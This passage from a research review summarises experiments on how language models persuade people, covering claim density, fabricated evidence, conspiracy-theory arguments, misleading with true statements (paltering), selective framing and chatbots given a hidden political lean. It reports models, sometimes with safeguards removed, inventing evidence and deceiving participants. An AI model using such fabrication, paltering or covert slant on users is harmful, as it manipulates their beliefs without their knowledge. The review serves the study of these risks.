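| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 / 27.8 | 78% / 62% | 11.8 / 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 / 22.3 | 82% / 72% | 10.5 / 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 / 35.3 | 73% / 45% | 9.0 / 11.8 |

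All four models made more claims, persuaded people more and became less accurate when they had to rely on information. Accuracy may have fallen because a model asked for 28 facts runs out of facts it can state reliably.

People can hear more true claims even when a smaller percentage of the claims are accurate. The information-heavy version of the March 2025 GPT-4o made roughly 17 accurate claims per conversation, up from roughly 7, and 10 or 11 inaccurate ones, up from about 2.

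The researchers also estimated the effect of combining every method that worked. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on the AI model, prompt, training and personalisation used. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed with the position. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate. The average across all conversations was 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate.

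Greater accuracy doesn't always make a model less persuasive. Under the information prompt, GPT-4.5 was as persuasive as the March 2025 GPT-4o and considerably more accurate. xAI's Grok-3 made the most claims, and more than half of them were wrong, yet it was less persuasive than either GPT model. Training Llama to imitate successful conversations raised its accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making it less persuasive. In the later study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

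### Do the false claims do the persuading?

If persuasive models make more false claims, the falsehoods might be what persuades people, or they might be a by-product of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling the larger Llama model to make up evidence whenever that seemed likely to work better than the truth. Its share of accurate claims fell by 2.5 percentage points compared with the standard information prompt. It was no more persuasive, with an estimated effect 0.73 points lower and an interval from 1.74 lower to 0.28 higher.

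This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the model made only slightly more inaccurate claims than before. Conversations under the information prompt in that experiment averaged about nine claims, so a fall in accuracy of 2.5 percentage points means roughly one more inaccurate claim in every four conversations. The result shows that giving this model permission to fabricate brought little or no benefit, but it provides almost no evidence about how well a skilful fabrication would work.

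The researchers also compared all their conditions while holding the total number of claims constant. In that comparison, one more inaccurate claim means one fewer accurate claim. If falsehoods persuaded people better than facts, conditions with more of them should have come out ahead, and in none of the experiments did they do so. The third experiment even favoured the truth. There, each accurate claim went with 0.31 points of persuasion, while the figure for an inaccurate claim was

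0.31 − 0.30 = 0.01 points.

Taken literally, this result means that only the accurate claims had any effect, but it may also reflect other differences between the models used in the conditions. Grok-3 was the least accurate model and was also less persuasive than its number of claims would suggest. If something else, such as its style, made it less persuasive, the calculation would wrongly attribute that to its false claims.

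The newer study, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, found instead that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The total number of claims explained 89% of the differences between conditions, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants seemed unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their impression that the other side had lied or made things up.

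Neither study gives any reason to think that false claims persuade better than true ones, but their results conflict on whether false claims persuade equally well. Both studies compare conditions that differ in many other ways, so they can't settle this. Experiments that restrict a model to accurate claims test it more directly. Still, the newer study implies that someone who only wants to persuade gains nothing by checking facts, because a model can keep adding claims without the false ones making it less persuasive.

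### Personalisation and conversation

Many people worry that AI will persuade by tailoring its message to each individual, but this added little in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who tried three ways of doing it. In the first experiment, some models saw the participant's initial score and written reasons. In the later ones, the researchers also used details such as age, education, party and trust in AI, both to train the persuading models and to help the reward model choose replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. The information prompt added about five times as much as the average for personalisation. Model scale also mattered more than personalisation. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times the computing power would add 1.59 points, and with a hundred times, 3.19.

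Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailored messages, but their American experiments would have needed more than twenty times as many people to detect a benefit of 0.43 points.

The two teams got different results for conversation, which persuaded people 2.9 to 3.6 points more than a single message in the British experiments but had no detectable advantage in the American ones. If conversations do better only because they leave room for more claims, a single message with the right facts should work about as well. Costello and colleagues found something similar. They replaced their dialogue with one message that answered the participant's own reasons, and it still reduced conspiracy beliefs.

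### When people aren't paid to listen

Participants in the British experiments had to stay for only two turns to be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that people found the conversations engaging. But the participants had signed up for a study and set time aside for it. Someone who opens a chatbot to plan a holiday may not want to spend nine minutes on evidence about green-belt housing, and a model can't deliver 25 claims to a person who leaves after the first. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested covert persuasion over a much longer period in a field experiment and found that it barely changed people's views.

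The participants weren't a representative sample of the country either. This probably matters less, since weighting the results by age, sex and education to match the census made no real difference.

Some of the effect lasts. A month after the first experiment, people who had talked with GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original change. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to their participants after five to ten months and found that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. Even this small remaining effect is hard to explain if people had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

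Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act on it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at moving people to political action. In their own charity experiment, they therefore gave Claude Opus 4.6 the narrower task of explaining what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked with Claude gave 21 pence more, and those who talked with professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

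## Experiments comparing arguments for true and false conclusions

Most positions in the British experiments were opinions about policy, so the results can't show whether a persuader has a truth advantage, meaning that it does better when its conclusion is true. Theory alone can't settle this, because a side with fewer true facts can invent evidence to compensate. To measure a truth advantage, researchers have to randomly assign the model to argue for a true answer or a false one.

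Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, compared arguments for true and false conclusions in four studies with 3,996 American adults. They treated conspiracy theories, which blame events on secret plots by powerful people, as false conclusions and the rejection of those theories as true ones. This approach is imperfect because some of the theories participants chose remain unsettled, such as the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

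### People who could go either way

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for believing and doubting it. They then rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. If they had instead tried to persuade sceptics and dissuade believers, they would have been comparing two different kinds of people.

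In the first two studies, the model was told to argue like a confident expert and allowed to invent evidence, whichever side it took. Participants sent four or five messages on average, and a typical conversation lasted a little over five minutes. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model cited supposed classified documents and independent laboratory tests, and the participant finished 99% sure.

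The table shows the average change in belief and the average accuracy of the model's claims in the first three studies. As in the British experiments, a language model with web access rated the claims' accuracy from 0 to 100.

| Study | Model | Participants | Change when arguing for / against the theory (points) | Accuracy when arguing for / against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 / −12.1 | 70 / 79 |
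| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 814 | about +12 / −13 | 77 / 89 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o under a truth constraint | 818 | +4.55 / −10.98 | 90 / 91 |

Neither of the first two studies found that arguments for true conclusions were more persuasive on average than arguments for false ones. Standard GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories as readily as the version without OpenAI's safeguards, so the safeguards made little difference.

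These figures are changes from before the conversation to after it, not persuasion effects in the strict sense, because no comparison group talked about something else. If people in Study 1 would have drifted 0.75 points towards belief anyway, the two effects would be equal, at 12.85 points each. If the drift were larger, arguing for the true conclusion would have had a slightly larger effect. The conversations clearly had a large effect overall, because the total difference of 25.7 points between the two groups doesn't depend on drift, but it's uncertain how much of that difference each side produced.

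In Study 1, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with only 7% of those who heard the case for it. Small changes were more common among people who heard the case for their theory. The model seems to have persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, and a smaller number to abandon one almost completely.

Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind, but they noticed the pattern only after seeing the data. The scale may also explain part of the pattern. Participants who started above 60 couldn't rise by 40 points, and those who started below 40 couldn't fall by 40. The average participant started at about 55, so probably more people lacked room to rise than to fall.

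In Study 1, participants rated the AI's arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than its arguments against them, by 4.11 to 3.84 on a five-point scale, even though the arguments for the theories were less accurate. About 20% of the claims made for the theories scored below 40 for accuracy, compared with 10% of the claims made against them. Participants also said they learned more new information from the arguments for the theories, and they rated the two models as about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading kind. One reason may be that the debunking model had to contradict something the participant half believed, while the other model agreed with them.

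### Correcting the false claims

After hearing the case for a conspiracy theory, participants read that the AI might have given them false information. A new copy of GPT-4o, with access to the whole conversation, then rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points in Study 1 and 14.6 points in Study 2, ending below its starting level in both.

This is encouraging, but few corrections happen under such good conditions. The correcting model had a full transcript and responded within minutes, and the researchers had already told participants not to trust what they had heard. That warning may explain much of the drop in belief, and some people may have lowered their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. The results therefore show that people can give up a new conspiracy belief soon after acquiring it, but not how well a fact-check would work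 a week later, when it reaches only some of the people who heard the original claim.

Costello and colleagues measured belief only within a single session, so their study can't show how long the new beliefs would have lasted without a correction. According to Bonnefon and Bago, in *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, a 2024 study in *Science* found that debunking conversations with a chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months. *Science* has since attached an editorial expression of concern to a study of this kind by Costello, apparently the same one. Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026) reports that the researchers found the data errors themselves and say the main conclusion held when they redid the calculations.

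### Telling the model to be truthful

Study 3 used standard GPT-4o again but removed the permission to invent evidence. The new prompt required the model to always use "accurate and truthful arguments" and to aim for both accuracy and persuasion. This constraint barely affected debunking, which still reduced belief by 10.98 points. Arguing for a conspiracy theory now raised belief by only 4.55 points.

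Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model didn't do what the prompt asked. It failed to argue for the theory about 15% of the time when asked to, but failed to debunk it less than 1% of the time. In many of these conversations, the model started arguing for the theory, brought in accurate facts, and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations.

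The overall average therefore mixes people whom the model tried to convince with people whom it accidentally debunked. If *x* is the average change when the model did argue for the theory, then

0.854*x* − 0.146 × 14.4 ≈ 4.55,

which makes *x* about 7.8 points. So when the constrained model did its job, it kept roughly two-thirds of the 12-point effect from Study 2. An earlier version of the paper describes this as a 67% reduction, but its own averages imply that about 67% of the effect remained.

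Weaker persuasion accounts for a little over half of the drop from 12 points to 4.55, and conversations in which the model switched sides or refused account for the rest. Both limit the harm, but only the weaker persuasion bears on whether truth persuades better, and that evidence is more limited. Costello and colleagues compared the conversations in which the model argued for a theory with debunking conversations about theories it would also have been willing to promote. Debunking was 3.2 points more effective, with an interval from 0.2 to 6.1.

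Study 3 has other weaknesses. The researchers didn't register its analysis in advance, and they recruited its participants separately from those in Study 2, who were about 11 years older on average. The age difference probably doesn't explain the result, because debunking worked about equally well in both groups. The prompt also both demanded accuracy and stopped inviting lies, so the study doesn't show how much each change mattered.

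The result fits the earlier example of two chatbots with eight and four favourable facts, in which a rule against false claims hurt only the chatbot with four. It may also explain why permission to fabricate brought no clear benefit in the British experiments. Most positions in those experiments probably had plenty of true facts to support them, while someone arguing that the moon landings were fake has far fewer to use.

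### Misleading people with true statements

Under the truth constraint, GPT-4o's claims in favour of conspiracy theories were almost as accurate as its claims against them, and the claims in favour still persuaded people. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering. A model that can't invent evidence can still emphasise suggestive facts, leave out the context that explains them, or place true statements side by side so that they seem to imply something false. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of how language models deceive, treats paltering as a separate category from making facts up and from only leaving them out.

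In Study 1, 178 participants chose the assassination of President Kennedy. To give an example that isn't from the study, a model could truthfully say that a US House committee concluded in 1979 that a conspiracy was probably behind the killing. But the committee relied heavily on a sound recording, and in 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the recording didn't show there had been a second gunman. A reader who hears only about the committee will probably think the official evidence for a conspiracy is much stronger than it is.

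As with the selective message about minimum-wage studies, checking each claim separately would find nothing wrong. To catch the problem, a fact-checker would have to work out what conclusion the whole message suggests and whether a missing fact would change it. That takes subject knowledge and judgement, and two careful people could disagree. Software that scans a model's messages for lies would have the same difficulty, as would any check for slant in summaries that contain only true statements.

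It is unclear how much of the remaining 7.8 points came from paltering, because Costello and colleagues didn't measure it but inferred it from the combination of accurate claims and rising belief. Average accuracy under the constraint was 90 rather than 100, so some claims were still wrong. Accurate evidence for a theory that might be partly true could also reasonably make an unsure person a little more confident in it.

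When the model had no truth constraint, it could raise belief in conspiracy theories with few falsehoods, so a high accuracy score doesn't make a conversation harmless. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 13.4 points in Study 1 and 9.7 in Study 2. These conversations may have been about theories with better evidence, so the figures don't show what would happen if someone made a typical conversation more accurate.

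The truth constraint also shows that GPT-4o could have avoided many of its earlier false claims. It became much more accurate when a prompt asked it to be, which would not have happened if it had simply lacked the right information.

### Newer models

The fourth study returned to the original prompts, which allowed the models to invent evidence, and gave them to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Each of the 1,272 participants talked with one of these models, running with its developer's ordinary safeguards. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to mislead people, unlike OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o, which had been willing to do so.

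The newer models also wrote more, averaging about 2,580 words per conversation, roughly twice as many as standard GPT-4o, while participants wrote about as much as before. If longer messages contain more claims, as they did in the British experiments, the extra length could make a newer model more persuasive on whichever side it argues.

Study 4 also looked at what people would say in public, since a person may half believe a theory without repeating it. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote an imaginary social media post and said how likely they would be to share it. The researchers scored each post by multiplying its stance, from −50 (strongly against the theory) to +50 (strongly for it), by the chance of sharing. A post with a stance of +30 and a 60% chance of sharing scores +18. Nobody had to publish anything under their own name, so the change in score measures an effect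 on what people intended to say.

### Questions with one right answer

Conspiracy theories leave some doubt about which side is true, but science and logic puzzles have definite answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used 30 such puzzles in four experiments with 1,057 people. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and participants had to decide whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9 (the correct answer is day 9). The researchers chose questions that people find hard, and participants got only about half of them right.

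The experiments worked as follows:

1. Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer.
2. They discussed five of the questions, one after another, with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. In the fourth it was either GPT-5 or another participant.
3. After each discussion they answered again. Some participants then learned the correct answer, and others didn't.

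In the first four discussions, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. This let the researchers test whether people learn to ignore an adviser that keeps getting things wrong. The model was allowed to lie throughout.

Some people change their answer for no good reason, so the researchers estimated how often this would happen by chance. They assumed that somebody with confidence *c* in their first answer would switch with probability (1 − *c*)/2, which ranges from one half for a person with no confidence to zero for a person who is certain.

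The first experiment's main test used the question that each person felt least sure about. The model persuaded people 76% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment, without feedback, also found no advantage for right answers on such questions. The fourth experiment used questions that people felt about 90% sure of. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with right answers and 63% with wrong ones, a gap just short of statistical significance. Human advisers had a much larger gap, succeeding 65% of the time with right answers and 33% with wrong ones.

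To see when truth helps, Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and the effect of its record could be separated from the effect of its current argument being true. Overall, the model succeeded 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. The table shows how the estimated success rate varied with participants' starting confidence.

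| Starting confidence | Model argues for the right answer | Model argues for the wrong answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | about 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | about 17 points |

The advantage came mostly from people who were confident and right. Those who were confident and wrong weren't much harder to persuade than anyone else. A plausible reason is that people who are confidently right often know why they are right, and can use that knowledge to test a false argument. Confidence alone is a poor sign of such knowledge, because 45% of answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

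### Conversations and bare hints

In the third experiment, some participants received only a one-line hint that gave the model's answer without reasons. On the final question, which people had answered correctly with great confidence, the model always argued for the wrong answer. A conversation changed people's minds 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a hint.

On the earlier questions, among people who got no feedback, conversations succeeded 81% of the time for right answers and 48% for wrong ones. Hints succeeded 25% of the time for right answers and 32% for wrong ones, so the right answers didn't look more plausible by themselves. Conversation seems to have helped because people could hear the reasoning and ask about it.

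This comparison may partly reflect the model's record, because after the first conversation, a model that argued for a right answer had usually been right before. In the first conversations alone, the success rates were 65% and 59%, too close to show a difference. The record probably mattered little, because people without feedback didn't trust a reliable model more than an unreliable one on the final question, but that finding is exploratory.

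Explanations can also make falsehoods more believable. In an older experiment with news headlines, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), misleading explanations lowered the accuracy of people's judgements by 14 percentage points compared with no explanation. The benefit of conversation may therefore depend on whether people can ask a question that the false argument leaves unanswered.

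GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 gave up their assigned position in 8% of the conversations in which it was false, but in one of 1,467 in which it was true. The sourdough puzzle caused nearly half of these concessions, because it is hard to keep claiming that a jar is half full on day 5 while explaining how doubling works. Without the concessions, the models' overall success rates become 81% for true positions and 73% for false ones, and the difference falls just short of statistical significance. But excluding them may understate the advantage of arguing for the truth, since part of that advantage could be that false arguments are harder to defend under questioning.

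GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. Jones and colleagues had removed the puzzles that caused most concessions, but GPT-4.5 had still conceded about 5% of the time when it argued for wrong answers to the remaining puzzles. A model that follows its instructions more closely may help its listeners less.

### A persuader that is always wrong

Although arguments for true conclusions were more persuasive, people discounted an unreliable model's arguments only when they learned the correct answers. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row went on to persuade 89% of people, and one that had always been right persuaded 90%. In the third, which gave feedback, the reliable model persuaded 67% and the unreliable one 21%.

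People without feedback resisted some of the false arguments, but they didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Even participants who learned that the model kept making errors couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them. In everyday use, feedback is often slow or missing, especially on political questions that never get a definite answer.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz and found signs of more caution. The rate at which participants followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their response to its correct advice didn't clearly change. The payments may have made people more watchful, although the quizzes differed in other ways too.

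In the same experiment, whether true or false arguments had the larger effect depends on the measure. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. The false arguments had the larger effect in percentage points (15.1, compared with 12.2 for the true ones). But only 29.8% of the answers could improve, while 70.2% could get worse. The true arguments had a clear advantage when each effect is measured as a share of the answers that could change. If arguments never pushed anyone the opposite way, the true ones corrected about 41% (12.2/29.8) of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, and the false ones turned wrong about 22% (15.1/70.2) of those that would otherwise have been right.

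### Where the two main studies agree

The results of Costello and colleagues and of Jones and colleagues are consistent once their confidence scales are aligned. In the puzzle experiments, 0% confidence means that a person might as well guess, which is equivalent to a rating of 50 out of 100 in the conspiracy studies. A conspiracy rating of 75 is therefore equivalent to about 50% confidence on the puzzle scale, and the researchers excluded everyone at or above that level from the conspiracy studies. The puzzle results imply almost no truth advantage among people that unsure, which is what the first two conspiracy studies found.

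Both teams also saw false positions fail because the model abandoned them. GPT-4o drifted into debunking under the truth constraint, and GPT-4.5 couldn't defend its answer to the sourdough puzzle. In such cases the true position wins because of how the persuader behaves, even if the listener is no better at spotting falsehoods.

The studies suggest that a truth advantage can arise in different ways. In the puzzle experiments, it came from listeners who were confident and right, even though the model was free to lie. In the conspiracy studies, it appeared when the model had to be truthful, even though listeners were unsure. Neither team paired confident listeners with a model that had to be truthful. In the puzzle experiments, the correct answer was also generally the one the model would have given if left to choose. A model might argue better for that answer whether or not it is true, so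 these experiments can't fully separate the effect of truth from the model's own tendencies.

The studies differ most on how models mislead. Jones and colleagues had a language model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations, including those with human advisers. Only 51 conversations, or 1.4%, contained misleading statements without any false ones. Models that argued for a wrong answer made false statements in 94% of conversations and misleading ones in 68%. Two researchers who labelled a sample by hand agreed only weakly about what counted as misleading, so the 1.4% is a rough estimate.

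Paltering still matters. The models in the puzzle experiments were allowed to lie and had little reason not to. It is also hard to defend a wrong answer about physics without saying something false, whereas true but suggestive facts about the Kennedy assassination are easy to find. Together, the studies suggest that models rarely limit themselves to paltering when they are free to lie, but can still persuade people by paltering when they are not. Misleading statements also correlated with greater success in the puzzle experiments, even after the researchers accounted for other tactics, but this doesn't show that the statements caused the success.

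### From conspiracy theories to policy disputes

In a policy dispute such as the one over a $15 minimum wage, which Chen and colleagues used, a truth advantage could apply only to factual beliefs, such as whether the increase would reduce employment. Many people are unsure about those facts. If they respond like the participants in these studies, a model allowed to invent evidence could persuade them of a false claim about as easily as a true one.

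Debunking may work unusually well on conspiracy theories. David Rand, a co-author of the conspiracy studies, told The Wall Street Journal that such theories are "particularly vulnerable to evidence", because most are highly implausible and lose credibility once people hear the facts. In an argument about the minimum wage, by contrast, both sides can cite the Congressional Budget Office. Requiring an AI to make only true claims would probably weaken both sides much less than it weakened the case for conspiracy theories, and might not favour either.

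Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, should carry over to politics more easily, because both sides of a policy dispute usually have plenty of true facts to choose from. Requiring an AI to say only true things would therefore remove the crudest falsehoods from political persuasion but leave much of its ability to mislead people.

Views tied to a person's identity might respond differently. Jones and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to politics or ethics. Knowing the right answer seemed to protect people in the puzzle experiments, but in politics people may also be confident because their party holds a view, without having any special knowledge of the subject.

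The conspiracy studies offer little evidence about political subjects. In Study 1, 56 people chose theories about the manipulation of American elections. The AI raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for these theories and lowered it by 5.6 when it argued against them, but the second estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or as large as 18 points. For COVID-19 theories, which 101 people chose, the AI raised belief by 20.5 points and lowered it by 17.5.

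Costello and colleagues found no consistent link between participants' political identity and how far the conversations moved them. Ideology seemed to matter in Study 1, but Studies 2 and 3 didn't repeat the result. A general tendency to believe in conspiracies mattered more. In all three studies, people with that tendency were harder to talk out of a conspiracy theory, relative to how easily the model could talk them into one. The political result is evidence against one kind of partisan effect, in which one side's voters are easier to persuade, but only for theories that participants chose themselves. Participants on the left and right may have chosen different theories, and the studies didn't compare left-wing arguments with right-wing ones.

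Effect sizes are also hard to compare across subjects. The 13.6-point rise in Study 1 was about 1.2 standard deviations, while *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports that one openly persuasive conversation shifted views on universal basic income by 0.36 standard deviations. This comparison may overstate how much easier conspiracy beliefs are to change, because Study 1 included only people who began between 25 and 75, so their starting answers had a standard deviation of only about 12 points. In a broader group with a standard deviation of 30, the same rise would be 0.45 standard deviations, not far from the result for basic income.

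## Experiments on reframing and selective emphasis

The truth-constrained model that Costello and colleagues studied could still mislead people, apparently by using true statements to do so (paltering). This kind of influence depends on how facts are presented, and it takes two forms. Equivalence framing puts the same fact in different words, as in the message about the 99.6% of jobs that would remain. Emphasis framing selects different facts or gives some more prominence, as when one side leads with the fall in poverty and the other with the lost jobs.

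If readers react differently to two wordings that contain the same information, the wording must be the reason. With emphasis framing, readers may learn new facts, so the effect could come from those facts rather than the framing. An experiment isolates the effect of framing only if everyone has the same facts, and few experiments on AI fully meet that condition.

### One claim in several wordings

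De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, come closest to testing equivalence framing. They built FrameRef, a collection of just over a million factual statements. A language model had reworded most of them in one of five ways. For example, one original states that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas. The authoritative version attributes this to a recognised authority on historical figures, and the consensus version calls it widely acknowledged. The prestige version calls him renowned, while the emotional and sensationalist versions use more excited language. A second model checked that each version still made the same main claim.

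To test whether wording affected people, the researchers took 40 of the claims, half of them true, and asked 120 people to judge 20 statements each without looking anything up. Nobody saw two versions of the same claim. Wording affected how often people accepted false claims (p = 0.038), but had no reliable effect on true ones (p = 0.23). The first result is tentative, because it rests on only 20 claims and its p-value is just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The two results also don't prove that framing helps false claims more than true ones. Proving that would take a direct comparison of the two effects.

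People who knew little about a topic accepted between 44% and 57% of the false claims, depending on the wording, which is about what guessing would produce. People who said they knew the topic well were more confident and more often wrong, accepting 66% of the false claims even in the original wording. They also accepted false claims with emotional or prestige wording significantly more often than chance, but the same was true of the original wording, so the comparison with chance doesn't show that the framing was responsible.

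The facts weren't perfectly constant either. Saying that an authority supports a claim gives people a reason to believe it, and if the claim is false, the statement about the authority is probably false too. Only the emotional and sensationalist versions come close to changing just the wording.

### What models do with a fixed set of facts

A persuader doesn't have to request such changes explicitly. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave models 160 invented scenarios, each with three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each model first wrote a neutral summary for the person who had to decide, then another on behalf of an institution that wanted, for example, more customers or more students. The models were never told to mislead anyone.

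When given an institution's goal, the 12 model configurations rarely left facts out. A small Llama model changed its selection of facts the most, but shifted the balance by only about one fact in every eleven summaries. However, all 12 moved favourable facts towards the front and described facts in ways that suited the institution, such as by turning a maximum cost of $8,900 into "just $8,900". The version of DeepSeek v4 that reasons before it answers changed the most. The share of pairs in which it put the favourable fact before the unfavourable one rose by 17 percentage points, compared with 6 points for GPT-5.4.

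This study controls the facts more tightly than any other in this area, but it measured only what the models wrote, not how readers responded. The models seldom omitted facts, perhaps because the list had only six, which fit easily into a summary. A model that summarises decades of research on the minimum wage has to leave most of it out.

### Summaries above search results

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, measured readers' responses. In April 2025 they showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral ones. Four in five participants also saw a 100-word summary that GPT-4o had written from the same results, following instructions to highlight only the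 benefits or only the harms. The comparison group saw only the search results.

The table shows how far opinions moved towards the summary's side, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 (could be chance) | 0.21 |
| Views on policy | 0.04 (could be chance) | 0.23 |

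The changes in attitude equal about 7.5 and 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Only the summaries of harms clearly changed people's intentions and policy views, but a direct test found no reliable difference in strength between the two kinds of summary. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, although when the two kinds were analysed separately, this difference was clear only for harms. The summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the topic, as one would expect if they were learning from the summaries.

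The summaries drew only on search results that everyone could see, so Xu and colleagues controlled which facts were available to participants, but not which facts they took in. Participants spent an average of about a minute and a half on the search page, and the summary gave some of them points that the comparison group may have overlooked. Some of the search results were also false (the researchers corrected them afterwards), so the experiment tested selective emphasis on a mixture of true and false claims.

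The participants also hadn't chosen to search for these topics and couldn't click on the results. Someone with a real question about raw milk might read further and find opposing arguments, or might stop after the summary.

### Two accounts of a strike

GPT-4o had been told to take a side in those summaries. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's ordinary answers can change opinions too. Their 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. The texts came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote three versions. For the default version, it simply played the part of a historian and teacher. For the other two, the researchers gave it a set of liberal or conservative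 opinions taken from survey data.

Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, rescaled to 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 2.5 points more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | about 5 points more liberal |
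| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | about 3 points more conservative |

The default text is an example of unprompted slant that persuades readers, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default text had no clear effect on any group, and there was moderate evidence from a further analysis that it had none. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but evidence of no effect is hard to reconcile with the overall result. The result also depends on using Wikipedia as the baseline. If its two articles lean slightly to the right, a neutral account would seem liberal by comparison.

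The liberal text moved all three groups of readers by similar amounts, while the conservative text had a clear effect only on conservatives. Both accounts were accurate, but the researchers didn't require them to contain the same facts. An account of a strike by 65,000 workers can focus on their grievances or on the disruption to the city, and a reader who had never heard of the strike would learn different things from each. The experiment shows that accurate accounts can move opinions in opposite directions, but it can't separate the effect of emphasis from the effect of new information.

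### Chatbots with a hidden lean

In a conversation, the persuader has even more freedom to choose its facts. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk with a version of GPT-3.5 that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. In one of two tasks, participants asked the chatbot about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a type of marriage that is harder to end. About 81% of them began by asking what the subject was, so the chatbot was mostly supplying information.

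The other task is better evidence about framing, because people already know what schools and police forces do. Participants played a mayor who had to divide money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed a chatbot their plan, discussed it and then made a final decision. Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. All four changes differed significantly from the changes made by people who talked with the neutral chatbot.

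Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the tactics in these conversations. The chatbots used similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, though the difference between them was close to statistically significant (p = 0.07). They differed much more clearly in what they emphasised. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equality and vulnerable residents. This pattern suggests that emphasis accounted for much of the chatbots' influence, but the researchers couldn't measure how much because they didn't vary emphasis separately or keep the chatbots to one set of facts.

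Slightly more than half of the people with a biased chatbot noticed the bias, and their answers moved about as much as everyone else's. This is only tentative evidence that awareness offers no protection, because noticing was not randomly assigned and those who noticed may have differed from the rest in other ways. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

### Suggestions while people write

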